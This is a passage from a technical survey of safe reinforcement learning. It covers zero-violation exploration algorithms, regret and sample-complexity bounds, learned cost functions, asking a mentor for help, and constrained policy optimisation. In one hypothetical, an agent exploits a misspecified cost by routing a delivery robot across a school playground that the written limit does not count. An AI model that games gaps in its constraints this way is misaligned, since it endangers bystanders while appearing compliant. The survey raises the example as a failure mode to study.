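Kitamura and colleagues assume a linear structure that makes this possible. A known function φ describes each state and action by d numbers, its features, and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

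P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′),

where μ is unknown and may differ from step to step. In a simple case, there are d unknown distributions over next states, and the features of an action give the weights with which it mixes them. The agent then has to learn about d distributions, however many states there are.

The margin of error also changes form. For features φ, it is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the states and actions the agent has seen at that step. The margin is small for actions whose features resemble those of earlier ones, even in a state the agent has never seen. If each state-action pair had its own feature, the formula would reduce to 1/√(1 + N), which is almost the margin from counting.

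Better estimates do not solve the planning problem, because the linear programme still has unknowns for every state. Kitamura and colleagues avoid it with a family of policies that a single number λ controls. The probability of an action is proportional to

exp[(R + λU)/κ],

where R is the optimistic estimate of future reward, including the extra that makes up for pessimism, and U is the pessimistic estimate of future safety. A small κ makes the policy choose the best-scoring action almost always. When λ is 0 the policy cares only about reward, and a larger λ gives more weight to safety.

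Before each episode, the algorithm tests the policy with the largest permitted λ. If that policy's pessimistic danger exceeds the limit, the agent runs the known safe policy. Otherwise, the algorithm tests the policy with λ = 0, and the agent runs it if it passes. If it fails, the algorithm searches between the two values by bisection. It repeatedly tests the midpoint between a λ that fails and one that passes, and the midpoint replaces whichever of the two had the same result. The agent then runs the policy for the last λ that passed.

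This λ plays the same role as the penalty on danger in the primal-dual methods, but those methods adjust the penalty after an episode has shown that it was too low. This algorithm calculates λ before the agent acts, and the agent never runs a policy that has failed the test. Raising λ would always make the policy safer if the estimates were exact, but it may not when they come from data. The search can therefore miss the smallest λ that would have passed, which reduces reward but not safety.

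The result is the first algorithm for this linear setting that combines zero violation, regret of order √K and manageable computation. An earlier method by Ghosh and colleagues allowed violations of order √K, and its computing time grew like K^H. Other methods guaranteed safety under the stricter requirement that every action be safe. Kitamura and colleagues think this can be too cautious, because a drone can briefly use a lot of energy as long as it does not drain the battery.

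The agent falls back on the safe policy in at most on the order of d³H⁴/(τ − c0)² episodes, times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of K. This bound no longer depends on the size of the state space, but it is still very large. For 10 features, 10 steps and a slack of 0.04, it is about 6 billion episodes, leaving out constants and the logarithm.

Kitamura and colleagues' method requires a known feature map that fits the environment exactly, instead of a small number of states, and it still requires a known safe policy with slack. For simplicity, they also assume that the rewards and costs are known, and they say that extending the method to unknown ones is straightforward.

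*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the combination of optimism and pessimism to models that the agent learns itself. The agent fits a probabilistic model of how the environment responds, plans as if the uncertain parts of the model were favourable to exploration, and enforces the safety constraint as if they were unfavourable. The proof requires sufficiently regular dynamics and constraints and well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, instead of linear features.

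## How much does staying safe slow learning down?

Staying safe doesn't change how fast regret grows with the number of episodes, K. Algorithms with zero violation have regret of order √K, and no algorithm can guarantee slower growth even without a constraint. But the known regret bounds for algorithms such as OptPess-LP and DOPE also contain a factor of about 1/(τ − c0), so dividing the slack, τ − c0, by ten makes the bound about ten times larger.

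### What a margin of caution costs

Suppose a learner knows the danger of the best permitted policy only to within a margin m. To be safe, it has to aim for τ − m instead of τ. One way to get there is to mix the best policy with the known safe policy π₀. If the best policy is exactly at the limit, each percentage point of π₀ in the mixture lowers the expected danger by 1 percent of the slack. Lowering it by m therefore takes a share of m/(τ − c0), and the expected return falls by

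m × [V_r(π*) − V_r(π₀)] / (τ − c0).

In the shortcut example, the best mixture earns 6.8, the detour earns 6 and the slack is 0.01. A margin of 0.001 lowers the return by 0.001 × 0.8/0.01 = 0.08 per delivery. The ratio 0.8/0.01 = 80 is the same Lagrange multiplier as before. The margin in episode k shrinks roughly like 1/√k, so the total loss over K episodes is of order √K times the difference in return, divided by the slack.

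Pacchiano and colleagues make the role of the difference in return explicit. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, a known safe arm with reward r and T rounds, their regret bound is of order √T times

1 + 2(1 − r)/(τ − c0).

With r = 0.5, this factor is 11 at a slack of 0.1 and 101 at a slack of 0.01. If the safe arm earns 0.95, the factor at a slack of 0.01 is only 11, because falling back on a good safe arm sacrifices little reward. In one of their simulations, the safe action had no danger, so the slack equaled the limit. Learning became harder as they lowered the limit.

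For tasks with many states, the published bounds overstate how much safety slows learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* compares them with the best possible regret without constraints, which is of order √(SAH³K) for S states, A actions and H steps. For 10 states, 10 steps and a slack of 0.04, DOPE's bound is 2,500 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. A factor of 250 is H/(τ − c0), the largest possible danger of an episode divided by the slack. The remaining factor of 10 comes from a step in the proof that bounds the errors in the transition probabilities too loosely, and the same step would inflate a bound for learning without constraints just as much.

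### A lower bound from two possible worlds

An upper bound may be large only because nobody has found a better algorithm or proof. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound. For any safe learner and a bandit with n arms, there is an environment in which the regret is at least the larger of

√((n − 1)T)/27 and (1 − r)/(21(τ − c0)²).

The first term also applies to bandits without constraints. The second is the extra loss from staying safe. With r = 0.5, this loss is about 2.4 at a slack of 0.1 and about 238 at a slack of 0.01. The theorem requires enough rounds for the loss to build up, about 217,000 at a slack of 0.01.

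The proof uses two worlds that differ only in the danger of one arm. For a limit of 0.05, a slack of 0.01 and r = 0.5, the important arms are as follows.

| Arm | Reward | Danger if the unknown arm is risky | Danger if the unknown arm is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe arm | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| High-paying arm | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Unknown arm | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If the unknown arm is risky, the best policy uses the known safe arm two thirds of the time and the high-paying arm one third, and earns 0.67. If the unknown arm is safe, it should replace the known safe arm in this mixture, which then earns 0.81. To have low regret in both cases, a learner must therefore use the known safe arm in most rounds when the unknown arm is risky and in few rounds when it is safe, so it has to find out whether the unknown arm is safe.

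Only the unknown arm can tell it. The two possible values of that arm's danger differ by three times the slack, and the proof assumes that each measurement of danger has random noise of size 1. Telling the values apart then takes at least about 1/(9 × 0.01²), or 1,100, pulls. If the arm turns out to be risky, each of these pulls wastes 0.29, because the high-paying arm is just as dangerous and pays that much more. The total loss is about 320, slightly more than the theorem states. (The published proof has slips in two constants and in the best policy for the second world, but the bound survives their correction.)

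Noise of size 1 is a pessimistic assumption for rare accidents. If danger is the probability of a collision, the outcomes vary much less, and the same argument gives only about 50 required pulls and a loss of about 15.

### Which bound is closer to the truth?

The upper bound multiplies √T by a factor that depends on the slack, whereas in the lower bound the slack appears in a separate term that does not grow with T. With four arms, r = 0.5 and a slack of 0.01, this term is larger than the lower bound's √T term until about 14 million rounds. After that, the lower bound is the same as for a learner with no safety requirement, while the upper bound still includes the slack factor, which is 101. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared slack in their lower bound is the best possible.

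A simpler example suggests that the upper bound has the right form. Suppose there are two arms, a safe one with reward 0.5 and a slack of 0.01, and a riskier one with reward 1. The riskier arm's danger exceeds the safe arm's by either 0.02 or 0.0205. The learner may use the riskier arm in 50 percent of rounds in the first case and 48.8 percent in the second. After a million rounds, it has at most about half a million measurements of the riskier arm. With noise of size 1, their average has a standard error of 0.0014, nearly three times the 0.0005 difference the learner would have to detect.

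The learner usually can't tell which case it is in, so it must stay at 48.8 percent throughout to achieve zero violation. If 50 percent was allowed, it loses about 0.006 per round, or 6,000 over the whole run. For longer runs, the differences it can't detect shrink like 1/√T, so the total loss grows like √T. This loss is also inversely proportional to the slack, as in the upper bound. This calculation is for a bandit whose known safe arm is also the safest arm. A learner that can find a safer policy than the given one may do better.

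A more recent upper bound keeps the same factor but shows more clearly what it multiplies. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, study bandits in which the learner sees some information before each choice. In a drug trial, for example, it might see a patient's characteristics before choosing a dose. The limit applies to each patient's risk, averaged only over the random choice of dose, so extra caution with one patient can't make up for too much risk to another. Their algorithm satisfies the limit in every round with high probability and has a regret of order

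(error from learning rewards) + (error from learning danger)/(τ − c0),

where both errors grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The slack therefore matters only to the extent that the learner is unsure about danger. A learner that knew the danger of every action exactly would need no margin of caution, however small the slack.

Pacchiano and colleagues had already separated the two errors in this way for nonlinear problems. Their bound depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits all the earlier data can still be wrong about a new action. Hu and colleagues avoid an explicit dependence on this dimension, but they assume that any average of possible danger functions is also a possible danger function, and that the safe action has the same known danger for every patient. The second assumption is strong in medicine, because a cautious dose may well be riskier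 for a frail patient than for a healthy one.

### Meeting the limit approximately or exactly

We can also ask how much data a learner needs to find a good policy, ignoring the reward it loses while learning. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answer this for a learner with a simulator, where it can try any action in any state and see a possible next state without endangering anyone. Tasks run forever with a discount factor γ, and the learner has to return a policy whose reward is within ε of that of the best permitted policy.

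If the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the number of samples is of order

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

which is also what learning without a constraint takes. If the policy must meet the limit exactly, the number is of order

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²),

where ζ is the largest slack of any policy. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. (They call exact compliance "strict feasibility", which is not the assumption usually known by that name.)

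Exact compliance multiplies the number of samples needed by (1/((1 − γ)ζ))², where 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total danger and ζ is the largest slack. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.5, this factor is (10/0.5)² = 400.

A small overestimate of danger can wrongly rule out the best policy, and the resulting loss of reward equals the error times the Lagrange multiplier. In the shortcut example the multiplier is 80, so keeping this loss below 0.08 requires knowing the danger to within 0.001. The learner must therefore measure danger 80 times as precisely as reward, which takes 80², or 6,400, times as many samples.

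Vaswani and colleagues conclude that learning with a constraint is as easy as learning without one if small violations are acceptable. However, their theorem allows the same error ε in reward and in danger. In the shortcut example, an ε of 0.08 is a minor loss of reward, but the same error in the collision probability would let the robot take the shortcut every time. An operator can use an approximate method and still stay within the limit by aiming slightly below it, but needs the extra samples to do this while giving up almost no reward.

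The same ratio appears when the agent must learn by running whole episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives bounds of order SAH³/ε² episodes for approximate compliance and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for exact compliance. Here, exact compliance applies only to the policy returned at the end, and earlier policies may exceed the limit. For tasks judged by their long-run average, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also gives a bound for exact compliance that grows as 1/(ε²ζ²). *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers several limits at once. Its method also tightens the limits to get exact compliance, so it needs a policy that stays below all of them by some margin.

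These results also suggest how regret during learning depends on ζ. A learner with zero violation can return a policy that meets the limit exactly by choosing one of its K policies at random. The expected loss of that choice is the learner's regret divided by K. With a regret of C√K, the loss falls to ε after C²/ε² episodes. If exact compliance takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(ε²ζ²), then C must be at least proportional to 1/ζ. The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues is for discounted tasks with a simulator, so this argument doesn't prove the result for episodic tasks, but the result agrees with the calculation for two arms.

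### Does safe exploration cost nearly nothing?

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) seem to contradict all this in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without receiving any reward, then gets a reward function and has to find a good policy without collecting more data. This is useful if an operator expects to change the robot's task often or has not decided how to score it.

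Huang and colleagues add a safety limit to the exploration phase and allow a different limit afterwards. They scale costs so that the danger of an episode is at most 1. They assume that the agent knows the cost function and a safe policy π₀ whose expected danger is at least a known margin κ below the limit. They also assume that, for every limit the agent may face, some policy stays below it by at least a minimum margin.

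Their procedure, SWEET, repeats four steps.

1. The agent runs its current exploration policy, starting with π₀, and uses the data to update its estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. For every policy, it computes an upper bound on how wrong these estimates could make the policy's expected return or danger.
3. As in OptPess-LP, it keeps the policies whose pessimistic danger (here the estimate plus this error bound) is within the limit, or only π₀ if π₀ does not yet pass a slightly stricter test.
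4. Among the remaining policies, it chooses the one with the largest error bound, because that policy promises the most information. Once π₀ passes its test and even the largest error bound is below a threshold, exploration ends.

When the agent receives its task, it picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose pessimistic danger is within the new limit.

A policy that was too dangerous to run during exploration may be allowed under the new limit, so the agent needs to learn about it too. SWEET does this through safe mixtures of policies that include the dangerous one. If the dangerous policy can make up a tenth of a safe mixture, the mixture's error bound is at least a tenth of the dangerous policy's, so reducing the mixture's bound to 0.01 reduces the dangerous policy's to at most 0.1. The proof requires the error bound to be concave, which means that a mixture's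 bound is never smaller than the weighted average of its policies' separate bounds. Huang and colleagues construct theirs to have this property. The mixture's error bound has to be ten times as tight as the one needed for the dangerous policy, which takes about a hundred times as many episodes.

This is where the margin enters the full result. Let Δ be the largest margin that any policy has under the exploration limit, and Δ_min the minimum margin for later limits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of exploration episodes is at most

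HS²A/Δ² × (1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²).

If no limit applies after exploration, Δ_min drops out of the bound. Without any constraint, Huang and colleagues set all the margins to 1, and the bound becomes HS²A/ε², the best known rate for reward-free learning. When they claim that safe exploration needs "nearly no additional" samples, they mean that their bound matches this rate in H, S, A and ε, with the margins treated as constants.

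The constants can be large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound without constraints is about 400,000 episodes. If Δ and κ are both 0.1, it rises to about 80 million, and a later limit with a margin of 0.1 raises it to about 4 billion.

The claim is therefore compatible with the lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues. Their slack term is also a constant when the slack is fixed, and it matters only when the slack is small. The lower bound also measures lost reward, whereas SWEET's bound counts episodes, which have no reward in its setting.

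SWEET's bound also separates two margins that most regret bounds treat as one. The known policy's margin, κ, appears only in a term that does not grow as the required accuracy increases. The factor that multiplies 1/ε² depends on Δ, the margin of the safest policy that exists. This suggests that starting with a barely safe policy mainly adds a one-time delay, provided a much safer policy exists. An operator whose only known policy is close to the limit may therefore benefit from letting the agent look for a safer one before it looks for reward.

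This advantage disappears in the version of SWEET for large state spaces. That version assumes a linear structure like that of Kitamura and colleagues, but the agent must also learn the features. To learn them, it takes a random action with probability κ/6 at up to two steps of each episode, and reserves part of the known policy's margin for the danger this may cause. The smaller κ is, the fewer random actions the agent can take, so 1/κ² multiplies 1/ε² here as well.

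## What else do the guarantees take for granted?

Besides a safe policy with slack, the zero-violation theorems assume that the agent starts afresh after every episode, that it sees how dangerous each action was, that the danger cost measures the harm the operator cares about, and that the environment stays the same. These conditions are easy to miss because papers tend to put them in the description of the model and keep the numbered assumptions for feasibility.

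### What happens after a crash?

In an episodic model, a robot that wrecks itself on one delivery starts the next one intact at the depot. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* builds this reset into the transition probabilities by drawing the state after step H from the starting distribution, whatever state the agent was in.

The proofs use resets in two ways. Resets cap the danger of an episode, and the mixing rule depends on that cap to set how often the robot may try an unknown policy. Resets also let the robot collect as much data about the yard as it needs, however many collisions that takes, because it can always restart.

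Suppose instead that the operator has one robot and cannot repair it. In the first yard example, the best permitted policy collides with probability 0.01 and earns 6.9 per delivery, or 69,000 over 10,000 deliveries with resets. Without resets, the first collision comes after 100 deliveries on average and wrecks the robot, so it earns only about 690, compared with 60,000 for taking the footpath on all 10,000 deliveries.

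A limit on the long-run average danger may not prevent a fatal collision. If a collision counts as 1 unit of danger when it happens and nothing afterwards, a single fatal collision adds only 1/T to the average over T steps, so a policy that is certain to wreck the robot has a long-run average danger of zero. The designer can avoid this by also counting danger for every step the robot spends wrecked.

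Theories of learning without resets usually exclude fatal accidents by assuming ergodicity. For Moldovan and Abbeel, this means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent following any fixed policy must keep returning to every state, and not in a fixed cycle. Even a robot that can choose to stay parked forever violates this stricter definition.

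### Learning in a single run

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) presents C-UCRL, an algorithm that learns in one continuing run. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses meets a limit on the long-run average cost per step. The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. A Mars rover might be in this position if its operators know how it moves but not which ground is hazardous. The delivery robot has the opposite problem, because it knows that collisions are bad but not how often crossing the yard leads to one.

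C-UCRL divides the run into phases of increasing length. In phase k, it does the following.

1. The agent runs a known safe policy, the baseline, for h steps.
2. The algorithm averages the rewards and costs seen so far for each state and action, and raises both by a Hoeffding margin, up to a maximum of 1.
3. It solves a linear programme for the policy with the highest raised reward whose raised cost is within the limit. The unknowns are the long-run shares of time that the agent spends on each state and action.
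4. The agent runs that policy for (k − 1)h steps.

C-UCRL's safety proof relies on known transitions, which let the planner calculate exactly how often a policy visits each state and action. If every raised cost is at least as high as the true cost, a policy that meets the limit with raised costs also meets it with true ones. Because the transitions are known, C-UCRL doesn't need the allowance for transition errors that caused most of OptPess-LP's hundred-billion-episode wait.

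The regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. After a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The power is higher because the proof uses only the data that the baseline collects. After k phases, the amount of this data is proportional to k, so the margins shrink like 1/√k. Phase k lasts kh steps, so its loss is of order k/√k = √k. Over K phases, the losses add up to order K^(3/2), which is T^(3/4) because T grows like K².

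Zheng and Ratliff assume that the baseline policy is ergodic, meaning that an agent following it keeps returning to every state. This is a weaker assumption than requiring every policy to be ergodic. The proof also needs the baseline to take every action in every state some of the time. The paper derives this from ergodicity, but it does not follow, because a policy can keep visiting every state and still never take one of the actions available there. A policy that keeps a robot parked therefore cannot serve as the baseline. The baseline has to try even the most dangerous actions, but rarely enough to keep expected danger within the limit.

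Suppose the yard contains a ditch that no robot can leave. A baseline that tries everything will eventually drive the robot into it. The robot then collects no more data about anywhere else, and the regret bound no longer holds.

C-UCRL's linear programme may have no solution at the start, when the raised costs can all equal 1. Zheng and Ratliff suggest running the baseline in the first phase until the baseline itself passes the test, but they leave to future work a proof that a solution always exists. The safety guarantee also covers only the average cost a policy would have if it ran forever. The agent runs each policy for a limited time, starting wherever the last one left it, and the expected cost over that time can exceed the limit.

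In simulations, Zheng and Ratliff compared C-UCRL with an algorithm that maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. In one task with three states, the agent could stay put or move on for a random reward and cost, and the average cost had to be at most 0.2. The penalised agent kept moving and broke the limit when λ was 1.9, but stayed in one state forever when λ was 2.1. C-UCRL stayed within the limit and converged to the best random mixture of moving and staying. In a grid world with a safer route and a more rewarding one over hazardous ground, the penalised agent again settled on one route, while C-UCRL learned the right mixture. These results illustrate why a fixed penalty fails, but all the tasks were small, and C-UCRL knew their dynamics exactly.

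Later algorithms also learn the transitions, but they do not guarantee zero violation. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) achieve regret of order √T and constant violation for tasks that are ergodic in the strict sense. For weakly communicating tasks, where the agent can travel between all states except some that it leaves for good whatever it does, their efficient algorithm has regret and violation of order T^(2/3).

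Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, reduce both to √T for weakly communicating tasks, and their algorithm is still efficient. It adds to the state a running total z of how far the agent has exceeded the limit so far. A function Φ turns this total into a penalty, which is zero for negative totals and grows at a bounded rate for positive ones. The agent's reward for a step that changes the total from z to z′ is

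r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′).

Over the whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total reward minus the penalty for the final total. The agent can then plan almost as if it had no constraint. But in primal-dual methods, the reward function changes with every penalty update, which makes good bounds harder to prove.

The bound covers only signed violation, and Yu and colleagues assume that the rewards and costs are known. Even the assumption that a task is weakly communicating rules out permanent wrecks when the robot could have stayed intact, so none of these results covers an operator with one irreplaceable robot.

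### What if the agent cannot see the danger?

Most of the algorithms with zero violation observe a cost after every action and estimate each cost by averaging their observations. The estimates approach the true costs only if the agent detects danger when it occurs.

If the robot's bumper registers only half of its collisions, the estimated collision probability in the first yard example approaches 0.02 instead of 0.04. More data reduce the uncertainty in this estimate but don't correct the error. The algorithm eventually lets the robot use the yard on half of its deliveries, which makes the true collision probability per delivery 0.02, twice the limit.

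A person may recognise danger that the sensors miss. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use such judgements to learn a cost function. An evaluator watches a recording of an episode and labels each segment unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point, and safe otherwise. Every state gets the label of its segment, and a classifier learns to treat a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

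The learned cost can overstate the danger but not understate it. An unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, so the classifier always labels it unsafe. The classifier may also label a harmless state unsafe. For example, if the robot passes the yard gate in 100 segments and 60 of them contain a collision, the classifier labels the gate unsafe. Any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost.

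The proof assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake and has labelled every state. If the evaluator overlooks a hazard more than half the time, the classifier may label it harmless. To save effort, the method requests labels only for episodes with enough unfamiliar states. In simulated robot and driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues report results close to those with a known cost function. They also reused a learned cost to train an agent with a different body, which gives some support to Achiam's conjecture that costs are easier to reuse than rewards. But the agent has to enter a dangerous state before anyone can label it, so the method does not make the learning itself safe.

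DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes ReQueST, a method in which a model of the environment generates imaginary behaviour and a user scores each step. The imagined episodes are of four kinds: ones whose scores the system is unsure how to predict, ones it predicts will score very high, ones it predicts will score very low, and ones that differ from earlier episodes. The agent starts acting only once the user is satisfied with the system's predictions.

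In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started at one corner in training and at the opposite corner, near the trap, in the test. Methods that learned from the agent's own behaviour found the goal quickly but never learned about the trap. ReQueST also used users' answers about imaginary visits to the trap, and its agent never crashed in the test. The method also worked in a car racing game, although the users in both experiments were simulated.

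ReQueST helps the agent learn which states are dangerous, but not which actions lead to them, because it needs a model of the environment before it can generate queries. DeepMind suggests training the model on random behaviour or safe demonstrations. But random driving in a yard causes collisions, and safe demonstrations contain none, so a model trained on them has to extrapolate to the dangerous situations that matter most.

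### A wrong cost and a changing yard

The theorems limit expected danger as measured by the specified danger cost. If that cost understates the true harm by up to ε at each step, the true expected danger over H steps can be as high as τ + Hε, where τ is the limit. In an episode of 50 steps, an error of 0.001 per step can raise a nominal danger of 0.01 to 0.06.

The agent may also seek out such errors, because it maximises reward within the written limit. Suppose a third route crosses a school playground and earns 10 per delivery, more than the yard's average of 9.6. The cost function counts only collisions with forklifts, and there are no forklifts in the playground. The best policy under the written limit is therefore to cross the playground every time, and a learner that does so has zero violation. ReQueST looks for mistakes of this kind by showing the user the imaginary behaviour it predicts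 will score highest. Chirra and colleagues note that it is hard to write down every danger in driving, where an aggressive lane change may be unsafe without causing a collision and people disagree about what counts as safe.

The guarantees can fail if the environment changes, even when the cost function is correct. A confidence interval combines old and new observations, which is valid only if they come from the same distribution. If the yard has had a collision rate of 1 percent over 10,000 trips, and the rate rises to 5 percent because the depot buys more forklifts, the robot needs about 3,300 more trips, with 167 collisions, before its average reaches even 2 percent. With twice as much old data, it would need twice as many trips. The algorithm will also keep falling back on the known safe policy if that policy becomes unsafe, for example because a cycle lane opens on the footpath.

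In the model of Stradi and colleagues, an adversary may choose new rewards before every episode, but the costs always come from the same distribution and the transition probabilities are fixed. The mixing rule uses only the estimated costs and transitions, so changing the rewards cannot make the learner unsafe.

Changing rewards make it harder to keep regret low. The learner updates one policy but runs a mixture of it and the safe policy, so it sees fewer rewards from the policy it is trying to improve. The proof relies on that policy's share of the mixture never falling below its value in the first episode. In the earlier example, with a limit of 0.05 and a safe policy at 0.01, this minimum share is about one episode in 25, which is enough for regret of order √K. Stradi and colleagues also prove that any learner whose violation grows more slowly than √K must have regret of at least order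 √K/ρ in some environment, where ρ is the largest slack of any policy. This confirms what the two-arm calculation in the previous section suggested.

No algorithm can guarantee zero violation if an adversary can also choose the costs before each episode, because the adversary could make even the known safe policy unsafe. The algorithm of Yu, Wei and Lee lets constraints change arbitrarily, but it does not guarantee zero violation.

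### Asking instead of trying

An agent that can ask a person what to do may not need a known safe policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has no resets or prior knowledge and cannot observe the costs. In each situation, it can act by itself or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The goal is for the agent's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the agent asks less and less often.

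In general, this is impossible. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. The range consists of 10,000 intervals, and in each interval one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Which action is safe in one interval reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least nine tenths of the intervals. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

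e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25),

or 1 in 77,000. The mentor is always safe.

The agent can succeed if it knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. For example, it might know that the mentor brakes whenever a forklift is closer than some distance, but not know the distance. It also needs what Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

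The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and uses the weights to choose an action. If the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. A mistake then adds a risk of at most Lε, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. With a suitable ε, this total goes to zero as the run gets longer.

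In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between "Heaven", where every later step earns 1, and "Hell", where every later step earns 0. Some definitions of regret compare the agent only with what was still possible in the states it reached, so an agent in Hell counts as perfect. Their definition compares the agent's path with the mentor's, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret over T steps is T − 1.

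The proof bounds how far the agent's states can differ from the mentor's by the total added risk. Each step earns at most 1, so the regret is at most of order T times that risk. If n numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, an agent in a one-dimensional world asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps. With ten dimensions, it asks about 530,000, so it still needs the mentor more than half the time.

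The agent must also be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume it can measure distances between situations perfectly and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. For example, if the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that used only size would put spots of 3.0 and 3.1 mm close together, and the agent might copy the wrong treatment.

Experiments in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* suggest that this assumption is a serious obstacle. In a video game, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could hand control to a mentor, but using several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations to decide when to ask did no better than asking at random. Asking whenever the agent was unsure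 of its next action worked better.

In this theory, the agent learns only from the mentor and never from the rewards it earns, so it cannot discover a better policy than the mentor's. If the mentor always takes the footpath, so will the robot. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

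Liaw and Plaut (2026) do not use a mentor, as Plaut explains. Their agent can instead decline to act and use a safe fallback, so the method still depends on a known safe policy. The agent explores outwards from familiar situations, on the assumption that rewards do not drop suddenly.

The table lists what each assumption does and what can happen when it fails.

| Assumption | Role | If it fails |
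|---|---|---|
| Resets | Cap the danger of an episode and allow unlimited attempts | One accident can end the learning |
| Ergodicity, if there are no resets | Keeps data coming from every state | The agent gets stuck and the regret bound fails |
| Observed costs | Make the estimates approach the true costs | The agent underestimates danger it cannot detect |
| Correct cost function | Connects the limit to real harm | The agent may choose harmful behaviour that costs nothing |
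| Fixed costs and transitions | Keep old data and the safe policy valid | The agent notices new dangers late and may fall back on an unsafe policy |
| A mentor and a reliable measure of similarity, in place of a known safe policy | Provide safe actions in unfamiliar situations | The agent copies an action into a situation where it is dangerous |

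## Do the guarantees carry over to neural networks and robots?

Most of the algorithms so far count visits to each state and action, which doesn't work for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, or for one with a camera. The linear features used by Kitamura and colleagues are one alternative, but someone has to know the right features in advance.

The robot can rely on smoothness instead of counting if similar situations have similar consequences. Suppose it has found that it has a 0.01 probability of colliding with a forklift when passing it at 3 metres, and it knows that this probability changes by at most 0.02 per metre. At 2.5 metres, the probability is then at most 0.02. An upper limit on how fast a quantity can change, here 0.02 per metre, is called a Lipschitz constant. The robot has to know it in advance, because measurements at 3 metres cannot rule out a sudden jump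 at 2.7.

Some methods assume that the environment is smooth and learn a model of it whose predictions are more certain near situations the agent has already seen. Others rely on smoothness in the policy. A neural network policy has thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them slightly usually changes the policy's expected danger only a little. The agent can therefore run its current policy to measure the expected danger, then adjust the parameters slightly, without any model of the environment.

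### Short steps from the current policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave the first general method for training neural network policies that guarantees near-compliance with the limit after every update. The method, CPO, uses a discount factor γ and works from the advantage A_c(s, a). This is the extra danger that follows if the agent takes action a once in state s and then goes back to its current policy π_k. The new policy π is the one with the highest estimated reward that satisfies

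V_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ τ

and stays within a "trust region" around π_k. The trust region limits the average KL divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much their action probabilities differ, to a chosen value D.

The expectation uses the new policy's actions but the states that the old policy visited. This is slightly wrong, because a robot that turns into the yard more often also spends more time near forklifts. Achiam and colleagues bound the error:

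V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ τ + √(2D) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The bound does not get worse from one update to the next, because the agent measures the danger of its current policy again each time.

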